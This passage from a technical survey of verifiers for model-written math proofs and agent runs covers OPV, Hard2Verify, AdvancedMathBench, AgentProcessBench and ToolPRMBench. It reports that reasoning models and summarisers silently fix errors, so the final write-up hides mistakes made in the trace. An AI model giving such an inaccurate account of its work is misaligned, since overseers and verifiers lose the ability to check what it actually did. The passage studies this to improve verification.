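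The team gives DeepSeek-V3 conflicting instructions. It must not add anything that is not in the original, but it must also write a solution with no logical gaps. The team also describes the trace as a "standard solution", which might lead the summariser to assume that it is right. *ODSA* (2026), a later system that also condenses derivations, has a more careful prompt that tells the summariser to "Extract faithfully rather than improve". The summariser must mark any claim that the original makes without support as asserted, so that whoever checks the summary can see the gap.

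Models can correct their reasoning as they write it up. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in the traces of reasoning models and let the models continue. On grade-school problems, the DeepSeek-R1 models they tested reached a wrong conclusion in the trace but gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. The write-up corrected the mistake without mentioning it.

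This was much rarer without planted errors. At most 1.9% of all grade-school runs reached a wrong conclusion and then gave the right answer, but most runs had no wrong conclusion to repair. Among those that did, the models corrected about 5% to 11%. The models were writing up their own work, and DeepSeek-V3 may repair more or less when it summarises another model's trace. Phan and colleagues also looked only at conclusions, so they would have missed repairs to a wrong step in a trace that ended at the right answer.

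Summaries also leave out failed attempts. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* describes Claude Sonnet 3.7 playing a game in which it had to make 24 from given numbers. When asked to summarise everything it had tried, the model listed only a small subset. This is mostly an advantage for OPV, which is meant to remove abandoned attempts, but it becomes a problem if the summary drops a case that the proof needs. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) addresses this by drawing its list of claims to check from the problem as well as the solution, so the list can include a requirement that the solution never mentions.

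A reader who only wants a correct proof can use the repaired summary and ignore the trace. But a developer who uses the verdict on the summary to reward or filter the trace would be training a model on mistakes that were not in the verifier's input.

### Use outside the benchmark

OPV was also run on 674,000 mathematics solutions from a public training set whose final answers had already been checked. It judged each solution eight times and flagged the 53,700 that it rejected at least six times. Experts reviewed 50 of the flagged solutions and found real faults in 44. In 19 of them, the solution had changed the problem or added a false condition. If the same proportion of all flagged solutions is faulty, they make up about 7% of the whole set. The true share of faulty solutions is probably higher, since OPV may miss some.

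To save computation, the team used the generator's own short solutions here instead of new summaries. Two of the six false alarms came from gaps in those solutions, not from bad reasoning. Some of the real faults are also lapses in rigour. One solution minimised an expression in a, b and c by assuming that a = b, because the two play the same role. It reached the right minimum, 297/8, and later asserted without proof that other cases give larger values. OPV rejected the assumption as unjustified.

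OPV can also help choose answers. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reached 63.8% with a majority vote over eight solutions. Weighting each vote by how often OPV accepted the solution raised this to 68.0%. With 64 solutions and 64 checks of each, the weighted vote reached 73.3%, 6.7 points above majority voting. This required 4,096 checks per problem, and a fair comparison would give the generator the same extra computation.

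No other team appears to have published results on OPV-Bench. Gao and colleagues at the same laboratory have since used the verifier, OPV, in Intern-S1-MO, an agent for Olympiad problems. After each round of reasoning, the agent condenses its work into lemmas, and a verifier checks each lemma several times before the agent builds on it. OPV checks the final proof and provides part of the reward during training. The agent scored 102 out of 126 at the 2025 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, as graded by human experts, above the gold-medal threshold of 78. This score is good evidence for the whole system, but it doesn't show how much OPV contributed.

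## Hard2Verify: checking proofs written by frontier models

Hard2Verify uses proofs exactly as frontier models wrote them, whereas OPV-Bench gives a verifier a summary that a second model has tidied up. Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce's AI research group released Hard2Verify in October 2025, a few months after AI systems first reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They wanted to know whether verifiers could keep up with the models they are meant to check.

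### Problems, proofs and graders

The 80 problems come from ten contests. Almost half are from the 2023 and 2024 IMO shortlists, the lists of candidate problems that the organisers usually publish a year after each contest. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one proof per problem, with reasoning switched on and no outside tools. The models divided their own proofs into steps, whereas ProcessBench used Qwen to insert the breaks. The team dropped garbled proofs and those with only a few long, dense steps, leaving 200 proofs with 1,860 steps, or about nine each. Of these proofs, 78.5% are for open-ended problems.

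The team hired 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. After the first grading, each proof went through three rounds of review. Grading took an average of 90 minutes per proof and review took 63, for a total of about 510 hours across the whole set. The annotators had the official solutions and could use software, including language models. If some of them consulted GPT-5, its score as a verifier on this benchmark may be slightly inflated.

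Pandit and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers disagreed. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what to expect. Two experts graded 48 Olympiad proofs from 0 to 7, giving the same grade to 58% of them and grades within a point of each other to 85%. The paper also cites an agreement rate of about 90% for contests that grade proofs only as right or wrong.

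### The strict rule

A step in Hard2Verify counts as correct only if its calculations are right and it follows from earlier correct steps, so a step that builds on a mistake counts as wrong. If a step uses a theorem, the theorem's conditions must hold and the proof must apply it properly. The annotators also had to check any claim that one case "follows by a similar argument" to another.

A missing case leaves no sentence to mark as wrong, so the annotators follow a separate convention. If the overall proof omits a case, they mark its last step. If the proof of an intermediate result omits one, they mark the step that states the result and every step that depends on it.

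The verifiers' prompts did not include these instructions. The prompts define a wrong step as one that contains an error or inconsistency, or that is based on an earlier error, and they do not mention missing justification or missing cases. A model that accepts a true but unproved claim loses credit, even though it may be following its prompt.

### One set of verdicts, three tasks

Hard2Verify has an every-step task, a whole-response task and a first-error task. A single list of step verdicts is enough to score all three. Suppose the experts and a verifier judge a five-step proof like this:

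| Step | Content | Experts | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets up the problem | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Proves a simple bound | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Uses a theorem whose conditions fail | Wrong | Correct |
| 4 | Builds on step 3 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | Proves a separate case | Correct | Correct |

On the every-step task, the verifier accepts all three correct steps and catches one of the two wrong ones. A response counts as correct only if all its steps are, so this one is flawed according to both the verifier's labels and the experts'. The verifier therefore gets full credit on the whole-response task. It gets none on the first-error task, because it marks step 4 as the first error instead of step 3.

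All three tasks use balanced F1, the measure from ProcessBench. For the first-error task, Pandit and colleagues followed ProcessBench and asked prompted critics directly for a step number.

### The scores

Hard2Verify tested 23 prompted critics and six PRMs. The table shows balanced F1 for some of them, along with the two accuracies used to compute the every-step score.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Every step | Whole response | First error |
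|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93.1% | 57.3% | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.3% | 47.6% | 62.3 | 72.8 | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 80.0% | 48.4% | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 |
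| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same kind of task in Hard2Verify. Harder problems probably do not explain the whole drop, since the model scored above 70 even on ProcessBench's Olympiad-level subsets. Hard2Verify also uses stronger generators, whose mistakes are subtler, and a stricter rule for what counts as a mistake. The experiments do not separate these causes.

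On the first-error task, random guessing scores about 10 on nine-step proofs, or 12.5 at best. The Qwen PRM's 37.3 is well above that, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (2.5) and the two Skywork PRMs (8.4 and 7.5) fall below it. Pandit and colleagues describe the Qwen PRMs as performing significantly below random guessing because they set the baseline at 50, the score of a verifier that is right half the time on correct proofs and half the time on flawed ones. A verifier that guesses would not find the first error in half of the flawed proofs.

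Random guessing would score 50 on the every-step task, because it would be right half the time on both correct and incorrect steps. The 72B PRM scores only 35.5 because the score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on the two kinds of step, which is pulled toward the lower one. The plain average of the two accuracies is 55.8, slightly better than guessing.

The every-step task also puts PRMs at a disadvantage. The 158 flawed proofs contain 780 wrong steps, about five each, and many of these are wrong only because they build on an earlier mistake. A verifier that found the first error in every flawed proof and accepted all the other steps would be perfect on the first-error task, but it would catch only 158 of the 780 wrong steps (20%) and score 33.7 on the every-step task. The prompts told the critics to count steps that build on a mistake as wrong, but a PRM can't be given this instruction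 because it follows whatever convention its training labels used.

This makes UniversalPRM-7B's lead over the 72B PRM, 60.3 to 35.5, less impressive than it looks. UniversalPRM catches more than twice as many wrong steps, but it also rejects a fifth of the correct ones. A proof with nine correct steps has nine chances to be rejected, and UniversalPRM accepts only 28% of the fully correct proofs, compared with 56% for the 72B model. It is also well behind on the other two tasks.

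### Accepting nearly every step

The 23 critics accept between 84% and 98% of correct steps but catch anywhere from 10% to 79% of wrong ones, so their ranking depends largely on how many wrong steps they catch. The weakest models approve almost everything, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct flags only 26 of the 158 flawed proofs.

Pandit and colleagues found that Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-ranking critic, repeatedly accepted claims that were only partly justified. In one proof, Gemini showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. In another, Claude split a problem into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS accepted both steps.

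There is some evidence that leniency is partly a habit that can be changed without making the model any better at mathematics. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, two of whom also worked on Hard2Verify, collected flawed solutions on which the same verifier caught the error in some attempts and missed it in others. They recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents its progress through the text, just before it wrote its judgement of the wrong step. Then they subtracted the average state before a miss from the average state before a catch:

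$$d_{\text{strict}} = \bar{h}_{\text{catch}} - \bar{h}_{\text{miss}}$$

Adding this difference to the hidden state during new checks makes the verifier stricter. Adding a second vector, built from correct solutions, makes it more lenient. A small classifier predicts whether the solution is correct, and that prediction determines which vector is used.

They tried this on FARE-20B, a verifier fine-tuned from gpt-oss-20B. On Hard2Verify's first-error task, the share of errors it located rose from 28.5% to 37.3%, and its balanced F1 rose from 41.5 to 51.1. The share of errors located rose much less for Qwen3-8B, from 18.0% to 21.5%. FARE-20B could evidently find some errors that it normally missed, but it still missed more than 60% of all errors after the change.

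### Size and reasoning ability

Parameter count is a poor guide to scores on Hard2Verify. gpt-oss-20B beats DeepSeek-R1, which is about 30 times its size, on the every-step and whole-response tasks and ties it on the first-error task. The ordinary Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B models score 53.5, 52.9 and 51.8 on the every-step task. All three score far higher than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (26.4), an older model that does not reason at length.

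Pandit and colleagues noticed that the ranking of critics roughly follows how well the models solve very hard problems, and they suggest that a verifier may need a certain level of solving ability. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of university-level proofs, allows a more direct test. It compares how well 11 models proved 31 problems with how well they judged 91 proofs of the same problems. Models that proved more also rejected more of the flawed proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49), so proving ability had little correlation with balanced F1 (0.21). Stronger provers may be stricter as well as better at finding mistakes. With 11 models, only the 0.78 correlation is clearly different from zero.

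Training can also make up for size. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, FARE-20B scored 41.5 on the first-error task, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 17.7 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 8.4. FARE-20B used about a seventh of Qwen's computation. Its base model scored 31.4 with reasoning set to low. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, the same base model scored 45.3 with reasoning set to high, so more reasoning seems to help about as much as FARE's 2.5 million training examples did. This comparison is rough because the prompts differed.

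### Longer reasoning and voting

Pandit and colleagues tested two ways to use extra computation on the every-step task, longer reasoning and repeated checks of the same proof. Raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased gpt-oss-20B's score from 59.7 to 70.9, gpt-oss-120B's from 61.5 to 74.6, and GPT-5's by about nine points. Repeated checking hardly changed the score when they ran gpt-oss-20B on the low setting and took the majority verdict on each step from 4 to 16 checks.

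Hard2Verify suggests that checking a proof is inherently sequential, so many rushed checks cannot replace one careful check. That may be true, but voting helps on ProcessBench, where the steps are also sequential, even if sampling explains part of QwQ's 22-point gain. The effect of voting should depend on how often a single check catches the error.

If a verifier catches a certain error in 70% of its checks, a majority vote over nine independent checks will catch it 90% of the time. If it catches the error in only 30% of its checks, the vote will catch it 10% of the time. Voting therefore improves detection of errors the verifier usually catches and worsens detection of those it usually misses. On a benchmark with plenty of both, the two effects can cancel out.

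Zhou and colleagues' results fit this account. The table shows results on the first-error task with a single check and with voting. The ProcessBench results are averages over its four subsets. Voting uses four votes on ProcessBench and eight on Hard2Verify.

| Verifier and benchmark | Errors located: single check | Errors located: voting | Correct solutions accepted: single check | Correct solutions accepted: voting |
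|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | 60.6% | 64.3% | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | 16.0% | 16.2% | 60.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, Hard2Verify | 18.0% | 18.8% | 78.6% | 92.1% |
| FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | 28.5% | 28.3% | 76.2% | 87.3% |

Voting helps Qwen3-8B find errors on ProcessBench, where the model already finds most of them. It does not help the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B on the same benchmark, so the task being sequential cannot be the main reason voting sometimes fails to help. In the last three rows, voting mostly removes false alarms, which tend to fall on different steps in different checks. Removing them adds only about one or two points to the balanced F1 on Hard2Verify, because the score depends mainly on the share of errors located, which is much lower.

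*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* rejects a proof if any check finds a flaw, which works better than majority voting when errors are hard to see. If each check has a 30% chance of catching an error, nine independent checks will catch it 96% of the time. On a set of graded Olympiad proofs, 12 checks raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 from 78 to 87 and Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 52 to 77, while majority voting had almost no effect.

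But false alarms add up too. If each check wrongly rejects a valid proof 5% of the time, at least one of nine independent checks will reject it 37% of the time. The rule therefore suits verifiers that rarely reject valid proofs. A more efficient version checks the whole proof first, then its halves, then smaller pieces, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini, this version scored 85 using a fifth of the tokens.

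### Asking for every step or for the first error

A prompted critic can name the first error directly, or it can judge every step and a program can then pick out the first one marked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5 when asked only for the first error and 62.8 when it judged every step. Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging each step makes a strong model check more carefully and so find errors better.

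The published percentages can be turned back into counts of proofs, and these point to a different explanation.

| Verifier | First errors located (of 158): asked directly | First errors located (of 158): every step | Correct proofs accepted (of 42): asked directly | Correct proofs accepted (of 42): every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99 | 107 | 33 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 81 | 22 | 34 |
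| o3 | 74 | 72 | 31 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 63 | 67 | 22 | 38 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 48 | 32 | 37 | 41 |

When Gemini judged every step, it located two fewer errors, but its score rose because it accepted 12 more correct proofs. o3 and gpt-oss-20B show a similar pattern. Asking for the first incorrect step may suggest that there is one, even though the prompt allows the answer "no error". Seed-OSS also accepted more correct proofs when it judged every step, but it located a third fewer errors, and its score fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Of the 23 critics, 12 did better when they judged every step and 11 did worse, so Pandit and colleagues advise trying both prompts on each model.

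The step verdicts also show that verifiers sometimes detect a flawed proof but pick the wrong step as the error. GPT-5 flagged 148 of the 158 flawed proofs and located the error correctly in 107. Gemini flagged 143 and located the error correctly in 81. For someone who only needs to reject bad proofs, these two models are much better than their first-error scores suggest.

### Checking their own proofs

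The three generators also served as verifiers, so Pandit and colleagues could see how each one judged its own work. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in the others'. Gemini's errors may be harder to spot, rather than Gemini having a blind spot for them, since GPT-5 also had the most trouble with them. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three verifiers to catch.

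The team then asked whether checking is easier than solving. When a model checked a proof it had written, it usually judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had gotten right when writing them. They take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier need not be as strong as the model it checks.

This baseline is easy to beat. If 60% of the steps in a proof are right, a verifier that accepts every step judges 60% of them correctly, and any verifier that catches a few errors and raises few false alarms will do better. Whole proofs are a harder test. Rejecting all 200 proofs would match the experts' verdicts on 158, while Claude Sonnet 4 matches them on 134 and GPT-5 on 184, or 92%. If experts agree with each other only about 90% of the time, as in the contests that Ospanov and colleagues cite, GPT-5's score may be close to the highest these labels can support.

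### Only 42 correct proofs

Pandit and colleagues do not state how many of the 200 proofs are fully correct, but the published percentages are consistent only with 42. A single proof therefore changes the accuracy on correct proofs by 2.4 percentage points. GPT-5's first-error score of 69.7 has a standard error of about 3.4 points, roughly twice that of a score on one of ProcessBench's larger subsets.

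The PRM results rest on even fewer proofs. The team tuned each PRM's threshold on 100 random proofs from the benchmark itself, and the percentages reported for the Qwen PRMs are also consistent with a set of 100 proofs, 18 of them correct. If these are the same 100, the scores are somewhat too high. If they are the other 100, the test is fair, but the PRMs and the critics judged different sets. In either case, the 72B PRM's score of 37.3 has a standard error of about five points. That is much smaller than its 41-point drop from ProcessBench, but about as large as its 4.8-point lead over the 7B version, which scored 32.5.

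The correct proofs are also unevenly spread across the generators. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the 200 proofs, and only four of those are correct. A verifier that recognised Claude's style, rejected everything Claude wrote and accepted everything else would reject 68 of the 158 flawed proofs and accept 38 of the 42 correct ones. It would score 58 on the whole-response task without checking any mathematics, which is higher than several of the models tested. Nothing indicates that any of them does this, but separate scores for each generator would rule it out.

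### Newer tests and the models of 2026

Few Hard2Verify scores have been published for the strongest models of 2026, so newer benchmarks are a better guide to what those models can do. The verification part of AdvancedMathBench, from July 2026, has 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-examination level. Kong and colleagues, some of whom also worked on OPV, chose proofs on which a 35B model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so easy cases are rare. Experts then read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. AdvancedMathBench counts a proof with only recoverable errors as valid, whereas Hard2Verify counts a proof with any error as wrong.

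| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1 if the reasons must match the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

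Verifiers still fail most often by accepting flawed proofs. gpt-oss-120B, the only model in both tables, rejected 80% of the flawed proofs in Hard2Verify but only 39% here. GPT-5.5 also makes the opposite error. It rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, such as when it treated a conventional omission as a real gap. Some of those objections might have counted as correct under Hard2Verify's rule.

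The last column shows how often a verifier reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 caught 73.3% of flawed proofs, but 55.1% when it also had to identify the flaw that the experts found. Another language model judged whether the verifier's reason matched the experts' reason, and it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

The form of the proof also makes a large difference. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses proofs written in a lightly formal style. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.98 out of 1 when it only had to judge whether a proof was correct, and 0.93 when it also had to explain its verdicts in detail, including the errors in incorrect proofs. A more explicit style leaves fewer gaps for a verifier to overlook, though these proofs may also be easier.

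Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier from Intern-S2-Preview, a 35B model. They rewarded it for matching the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts. The verifier at first became too strict because most of the expert-labelled proofs were flawed, and they corrected this by adding about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples. On 94 held-out proofs, it scored 79.1 with a single check, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Its score rose to 82.1 when it checked each proof eight times and accepted only those that passed every time.

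This is the best evidence so far that a fairly small trained verifier can beat a frontier model at checking hard proofs, but the test had only 94 proofs. The training data also included other proofs of the benchmark's problems, with the experts' comments, so the verifier may have learned where proofs of those problems tend to go wrong, an advantage it would not have on a new problem.

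## Outside mathematics: tool-using agents and scientific reasoning

An agent is a language model that works through tools, such as a search engine, a command line or an airline's booking system. Its steps are actions, and some, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard to reverse. Whether a step is right often depends on facts outside the text, such as what a web page contains or what a refund policy allows. A verifier that checks algebra well may therefore check agents' steps poorly. It may also do poorly on biology answers or logic puzzles.

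### Why agents need a neutral label

AgentProcessBench contains 1,000 agent runs with 8,509 steps, where a step is one message from the agent, including any tool call. Fan and colleagues ran five agents, ranging from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to GPT-5, on the same 200 tasks, 50 from each of four existing benchmarks. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GAIA has harder research tasks on the open web. BFCL tests calls to software functions, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service under a company's rules.

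Experts labelled each step +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral) or −1 (wrong or harmful). In the illustrative run below, an agent answers the question of who was mayor when a city's museum opened. The last column gives an imaginary verifier's labels.

| Step | What the agent does | Experts | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the museum's website, which times out | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | Searches for the museum and finds an article about it | +1 | +1 |
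| 3 | Takes the date of a renovation, 1987, for the opening date | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | Searches for the mayor in 1987 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | Rereads the article and corrects the date to 1962 | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | Finds the mayor in 1962 and answers | +1 | +1 |

Step 1 shows why tool-use steps need a neutral label as well as "correct" and "wrong". Trying the official website was sensible, and the timeout was not the agent's fault. If a PRM learned to score such steps as wrong, it would discourage agents from looking things up. But the step also achieved nothing, so scoring it as correct would reward agents for opening pages at random. A neutral label is less necessary in mathematics because solutions rarely include attempts whose results could not have been known in advance.

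The search in step 4 is good except that it uses the wrong year. The step gets −1 because it depends on the mistake in step 3, which the agent does not correct until step 5.

Unlike the prompts in Hard2Verify, the verifiers' prompt explains the labelling rules in detail. For example, repeating a failed action without changing anything usually turns a 0 into a −1. The verifier must judge each step only on the information available at that point, but it may also give a 0 to a false statement that no later step relies on, which it can check only by looking ahead. It can look ahead in this test because it is given the whole run, but a verifier that had to stop an agent from deleting a file could not.

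### How far to trust the labels

Two experts labelled each run independently and settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, they agreed on 89.1% of steps. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most steps are correct and two people who often answer +1 will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both people assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.767, which implies that $p_e$ is about 0.53. The experts disagreed on 11% of steps, about a quarter of the 47% expected by chance.

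The experts had seen suggested labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they clearly did not copy them all. To check for a subtler influence, Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 of the runs without suggestions. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of steps, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions probably made the work easier without introducing much systematic bias.

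That conclusion is plausible, but the two percentages do not establish it. The 89.1% comes from pairs of people who had seen the same suggestions, which could have made their answers more alike. The 84.06% compares the new labels with final labels that two experts had already discussed, which should be easier to match than one person's first attempt. Bias from the suggestions would produce a gap in this direction, but so would suggestions that helped people notice real mistakes in long runs. A better test would check whether the original labels agree with the three models more often than the new labels do.

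DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 were later tested as verifiers, so any bias from their suggestions should have raised their scores. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, which had supplied no suggestions, still scored highest.

### Two metrics, and agents that give up early

Step accuracy is the share of all steps, pooled across runs, on which the verifier's label matches the experts'. In the museum example, the verifier matches on four of the six steps and scores 67%. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the verifier's first −1 falls on the same step as the experts' first −1. A run also counts as correct if neither gives a −1. The verifier in the example gets no credit because its first −1 is on step 4, while the experts' is on step 3.

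Long runs affect step accuracy more than short ones. τ²-Bench, for example, supplies a quarter of the runs but about 40% of the steps. First-error accuracy, however, gives every run equal weight.

Run length also distorts comparisons between agents based on their share of correct steps. Suppose two agents fail a hard task, each taking two correct steps before making the same mistake. The weaker agent gives up immediately, so two of its three steps are correct, or 67%. The stronger agent continues for five more steps, all of which depend on the mistake, so only two of its eight steps are correct, or 25%. Fan and colleagues found this pattern in the smallest agent, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps.

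Neither metric balances correct steps against wrong ones the way ProcessBench's F1 does. The published proportions imply that about 63% of steps are labelled +1, so a verifier that gave every step +1 would have a step accuracy of about 63%. It might also get around 40% of runs right on first errors, because the agents completed 472 of the 1,000 tasks and few of the steps in those runs are wrong.

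### Scores for small and large models

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models, all of them prompted critics with no training for the task. The table shows a selection.

| Verifier | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, with thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, with thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, with thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
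| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, with thinking | 63.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 60.0% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.3% | 37.5% |

Eight of the 20 models have a lower step accuracy than a verifier that always answers +1. They include every model with 4 billion parameters or fewer, but also Llama-3.3-70B. These models catch some errors, but they mislabel enough good steps to cancel the benefit. As in mathematics, a newer small model can beat an older large one. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 scores higher than Llama-3.3-70B on both measures.

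Gemini's 81.6% may be close to the highest possible score, because the people who labelled 100 runs without suggestions matched the official labels only 84% of the time. Models have more room to improve at finding the first error, especially in long runs. On the longest quarter of runs in each source, first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points, depending on the model, while step accuracy fell by 4 to 13.

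Small models also seem to lose more accuracy on harder tasks. Qwen3-4B's step accuracy is 22.8 points lower on GAIA than on HotpotQA, while Gemini-3-Flash-Preview without thinking loses only 2.9 points. Part of the drop comes from the mix of labels. Answering +1 every time would score about 53% on HotpotQA and 38% on GAIA, so a model that accepts too many steps loses about 15 points without getting any worse at checking.

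Fan and colleagues report that models struggle to tell neutral steps from wrong ones, but in their detailed results, Gemini and the 30B Qwen model also often label neutral steps +1. Neutral steps are hard to judge locally because it may become clear whether a search was useful only when the agent uses what it found, or fails to. Only about 5% of steps are neutral, so misjudging them can account for at most about 5 of the 18 points that Gemini loses. Both models also accept many wrong steps, the Qwen model more often than Gemini.

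Newer tests show the same gap between large and small models. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) applies the three labels and the rule about dependent steps to coding agents. GPT-5.5 agreed best with the human labels, while GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse at judging steps. AgentProcessBench leaves out agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) covers them using CUAStepBench, which labels every step of their runs across 177 applications.

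### Judging steps and judging the outcome

The same prompt also asks the verifier whether the agent completed its task. Across the 20 models, accuracy on this final verdict correlates with step accuracy at 0.814. The models range from 3 billion parameters to the frontier models of the time, so general ability probably explains much of the correlation. Some models with almost the same accuracy on the final verdict, about 57%, still differ clearly in step accuracy.

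In mathematics, models' skill at finding bad steps was only weakly related to their skill at picking good answers. To see whether step labels help with agents, Fan and colleagues had five models choose among eight runs for each of a set of GAIA tasks. All five models made more right choices when they used step labels to choose among the runs they judged successful than when they took the first such run. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/53, so the test apparently had 53 tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, step labels raised the number of right choices from 30 to 34. The gains for the other judges ranged from one task to eight. Majority voting got 26 tasks right, and three of the five judges beat that with step labels.

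The same 53 tasks provide the only test of whether counting dependent steps as wrong is useful. When the judges labelled each step on its own merits, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 34 tasks to 27 and Gemini from 31 to 28, while DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking rose from 26 to 28. Fan and colleagues suggest that counting dependent steps as wrong helps judges that can follow a chain of errors. The evidence comes mainly from DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, since the other two results changed by only two or three tasks.

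Training a verifier on agent runs seems to help. Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 800 of the labelled runs, and step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%, about the level of GPT-5.2-Chat. About eight points of the gain could have come from learning to answer +1 more often, but the rest could not. However, the model had the advantage of being tested on runs from the same four sources it was trained on. Each task also has five runs, so the model had a further advantage if runs of the same task ended up on both sides of the split.

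Training on outcomes alone helps much less with agents than with mathematics. TIPS raised a 4B reasoning model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2, but it raised first-error accuracy on AgentProcessBench by only 5.4 points for a model of the same size. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced TIPS, attributes the smaller gains to a looser link between steps and outcomes. Judging a final answer in mathematics usually requires checking each step, but an agent may fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, which may leave no clearly wrong step for the verifier to find.

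### ToolPRMBench: does specialised training pay?

*ToolPRMBench* avoids the neutral label by having the verifier pick the better of two possible next actions, given the run so far and descriptions of the available tools. Random guessing scores 50%. The verifier sees nothing that happens afterwards, so the test is closer to live use than AgentProcessBench is.

The team built the pairs in two ways. In offline sampling, a model proposes a next action at some point in a correct reference run, and if it differs from the reference action, the two form a pair. In online sampling, an agent works freely from the start, and if it fails, a language model finds the first wrong action and writes a better one. GPT-5, Gemini-3-flash and Claude-4.5-haiku then voted on whether the supposedly correct action was better. The team kept pairs with three votes in favour, dropped those with none and had people check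 some of the rest. In a sample of 100 verified pairs, human judgements agreed with the result 96% of the time.

In one pair, the user wants to copy some files into another folder. The rejected action gives the copy command full file paths, which would work on most computers. But this tool accepts only names in the current folder, so the right action is to change folders first. A verifier can judge this pair correctly only by reading the tool's description.

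The team trained three specialised verifiers from Qwen3-4B on pairs from two of the four sources, BFCL and ToolSandbox. They trained ToolPRM-Base to name the better action, and ToolPRM-CoT to reproduce a larger model's explanations as well. They trained ToolPRM-GRPO with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct choice. The table gives the average accuracy on new pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox, and on pairs from GTA and ToolTalk, the two sources not used in training.

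| Verifier | Sources used in training | New sources | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
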